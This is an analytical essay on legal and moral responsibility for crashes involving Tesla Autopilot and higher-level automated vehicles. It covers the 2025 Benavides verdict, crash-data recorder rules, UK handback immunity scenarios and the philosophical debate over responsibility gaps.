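The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was a few miles from home, driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Florida. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on such a road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

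He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road was about to end at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert that didn't explain why. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

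McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he could have avoided the crash by watching the road. But he said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In three months, the car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing to use Autopilot. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but its software let him use it on Card Sound Road.

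The victims' side argued that the design was defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera, and didn't brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that McGee alone had caused it.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, those of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million.

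| | Full amount | Tesla has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, so the jury's division of fault didn't reduce them. Tesla therefore owes almost twice the victims' total losses, although the jury held it responsible for a third of the crash. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

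The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. With the same division of fault, a driver suing Tesla would have collected nothing in most American states, which bar claims by people who were mostly to blame.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, argues that the verdict punishes a company for offering one safety technology without adding others, and will discourage companies from offering any. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court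 to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

### What a supervised car can't test

An earlier jury cleared Tesla in a suit that two passengers brought over a crash (Fortune, 2023). Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has settled other suits. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that it had settled one over a pedestrian's death in Arizona. *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (Carscoops, 2026) covers another in September. A settlement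 ends a case before a jury divides the fault, so there are few verdicts to compare.

All these cases involve Level 2 systems, and under United Nations rules the driver always remains responsible for controlling such a car. On the all-at-once view, responsibility never left McGee, so the verdict can't show whether people would accept a clean transfer. McGee was also pressing the accelerator while the car steered, so both were in control.

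The verdict shows that a driver's duty to supervise doesn't fully protect the manufacturer. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had accepted that driving was his job. A similar argument could help a Level 3 driver who crashes just after taking over. She would be in control, but she could argue that the request to take over came too late or didn't make clear what was wrong.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient on the makers of cars that people and machines drive together, and concluded that regulators might have to set the rules instead. The Benavides jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which is hardly lenient. Two verdicts, one against the prediction and one roughly in line with it, are not enough to show whether it is right.

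### What the car records

To work out whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash, investigators need to know when the feature was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when she did. Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a car with a highly automated driving function to store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. After a crash, the car's owner must make sure that others involved get the data if they need it for a legal claim.

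These records show the order of events but not how well anyone drove. The 2026 UN rules require more from the recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists time-stamped entries for switching the feature on and off, leaving its operational design domain and falling back to a safe state. During an event such as a collision, the recorder also stores the car's motion and sensor data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, adds the takeover request and the start of any emergency manoeuvre.

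The recorder must also keep images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The seven seconds beforehand are shorter than a ten-second transition period. If a driver takes the wheel eight seconds after the car's request and crashes two seconds later, the images begin three seconds after the request. Investigators would know when the car issued the request but might not be able to see the road at that moment, which they would need to judge whether the request should have come sooner.

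The data is useful only to people who can get it. Tesla told the Benavides family's lawyers that it could not recover some of the data from McGee's car, and the lawyers obtained it with a hacker's help, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*. Tesla points out that the judge rejected the accusation that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Even so, victims should be able to get the data without a hacker. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, anyone entitled to the data could read it through an interface that follows a public standard. The car's own display would also show the record of when the feature was switched on and off, though data protection rules could restrict access to the exact times.

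An accurate record of who was in control at impact can still be misleading. When Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash, McGee's car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. At 62 mph it needed about 55 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time. If liability depended only on who was in control at impact, McGee would be treated as the only driver in a crash that braking could no longer prevent. A manufacturer could then avoid liability by making its software switch off whenever a crash looked likely. The American road safety regulator guards against this in its statistics by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

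The opposite mistake is to assume that the car was driving because the feature was on. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told investigators that Full Self-Driving was engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A recorder therefore has to store overrides as well as whether the feature was on.

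Clock errors matter most when investigators compare the car's record with an outside record. Suppose a roadside camera catches the woman's car speeding at 14:20:05, one second before she takes the wheel. If the car's clock is two seconds slow, its record puts her takeover at 14:20:04, and she seems to have been driving when the camera caught the car. The interval between the request and the takeover would still be right, because the same clock timed both. Investigators can correct the error if one event, such as a collision, appears in both records. Satellite time, which German law requires, should prevent most such errors.

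### Two seconds after the handback

Suppose the woman is travelling at 110 km/h in Britain when the car issues a transition demand. She takes the wheel after six seconds and crashes two seconds later, before the transition period ends. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still protects her from prosecution for the results of the car's earlier driving, unless she contributed to them by driving less well than a careful and competent driver would "in the circumstances".

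| What happened | Did the car's driving cause it? | Did her driving fall short and contribute? | Is she immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car was speeding towards a stationary queue, and she braked as soon as she could | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, but she was still putting her book away and never braked | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| The car was safely in its lane, and she jerked the wheel and hit a van | No | Probably | No |

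In the first case, the queue was about 61 metres away when the driver took over. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, she would hit it at about 97 km/h. Even if she braked instantly, she would hit it at about 32 km/h. The car caused the crash by handing over so close to the queue, and no driver could have prevented it.

The second case is harder. She should have braked, but braking after a normal reaction time would have slowed the car by only 13 km/h before it hit the queue. Her lawyer could argue that the crash would have happened anyway, and the prosecution could reply that a slower crash might not have killed anybody. The court can't divide the blame as the Florida jury did, because under the Act she either has the immunity or doesn't.

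In the third case, the car did nothing wrong while it was driving, so the driver has no immunity, but she may still be innocent of careless driving. That could depend on whether the court compares her with someone who had just looked up from a book or with someone who had been driving all along. Drivers steer unsteadily for a while after a handback, so a slightly clumsy movement two seconds after taking over may be the best a careful driver can do. The same question arises over the words "in the circumstances" whenever the car's driving did contribute to the crash.

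A fairer comparison would be with someone who had just looked up, because the law had allowed her to read. But participants in Beckers and colleagues' experiment knew that the driver was less able to respond and made no allowance for it. Magistrates and jurors may do the same unless an expert explains how long drivers take to recover. She would also need the car's record to prove that the immunity applies.

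### When nobody deserves the blame

In the first case, the driver isn't to blame. The engineers may not be either, if they tested the software carefully and it had never before failed to slow down for a queue. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) summarises the argument that a person can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways nobody could predict or control, so it may do harm for which nobody is responsible.

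Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that systems can cause such gaps by being opaque and complex, even if they don't learn. They distinguished four kinds of gap, which the table applies to the crash.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Nobody could have foreseen the software's mistake |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies | The regulator can't explain why it approved the car |
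| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The engineers can't tell the victim's family why the car didn't slow down |
| Active responsibility | People who see and meet their obligations beforehand | Nobody at the company thinks that testing for queues is their job |

The culpability gap is probably smaller than Matthias's argument suggests. Engineers can't predict each mistake the software will make, but they can estimate how often it will make one, and their company decides whether that rate is low enough to sell the car. If the rate is too high or the testing was careless, somebody deserves blame for a crash even if nobody foresaw it. A gap remains when a careful company sells a car that is safer than human drivers and it still kills someone, but the same is true of other products, such as a well-made tyre that bursts.

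A person can be legally liable without deserving blame, as the keeper of a car can be in Germany. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2015 paper by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, applies this idea to self-driving cars. They think it is wrong to blame a user for failing to intervene unless she had a real chance to do so. But they would accept making all users share the cost of crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because they all take the risk of using such cars.

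This reply works for compensation, which doesn't require finding a culprit. It is less satisfying for a family who want someone punished, and a court that tried to satisfy them could punish the driver for being nearest, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Families who want to know what happened need an investigation and a good record more than a conviction.

Compensating people after they are harmed also does little to close the active responsibility gap, which exists before any crash. Britain partly addresses this gap by requiring every authorised car to have a company responsible for its driving from the start. That company still has to assign someone to look for cases where the software misses stationary queues, and give that person the power to stop the cars from driving themselves until the fault is fixed.
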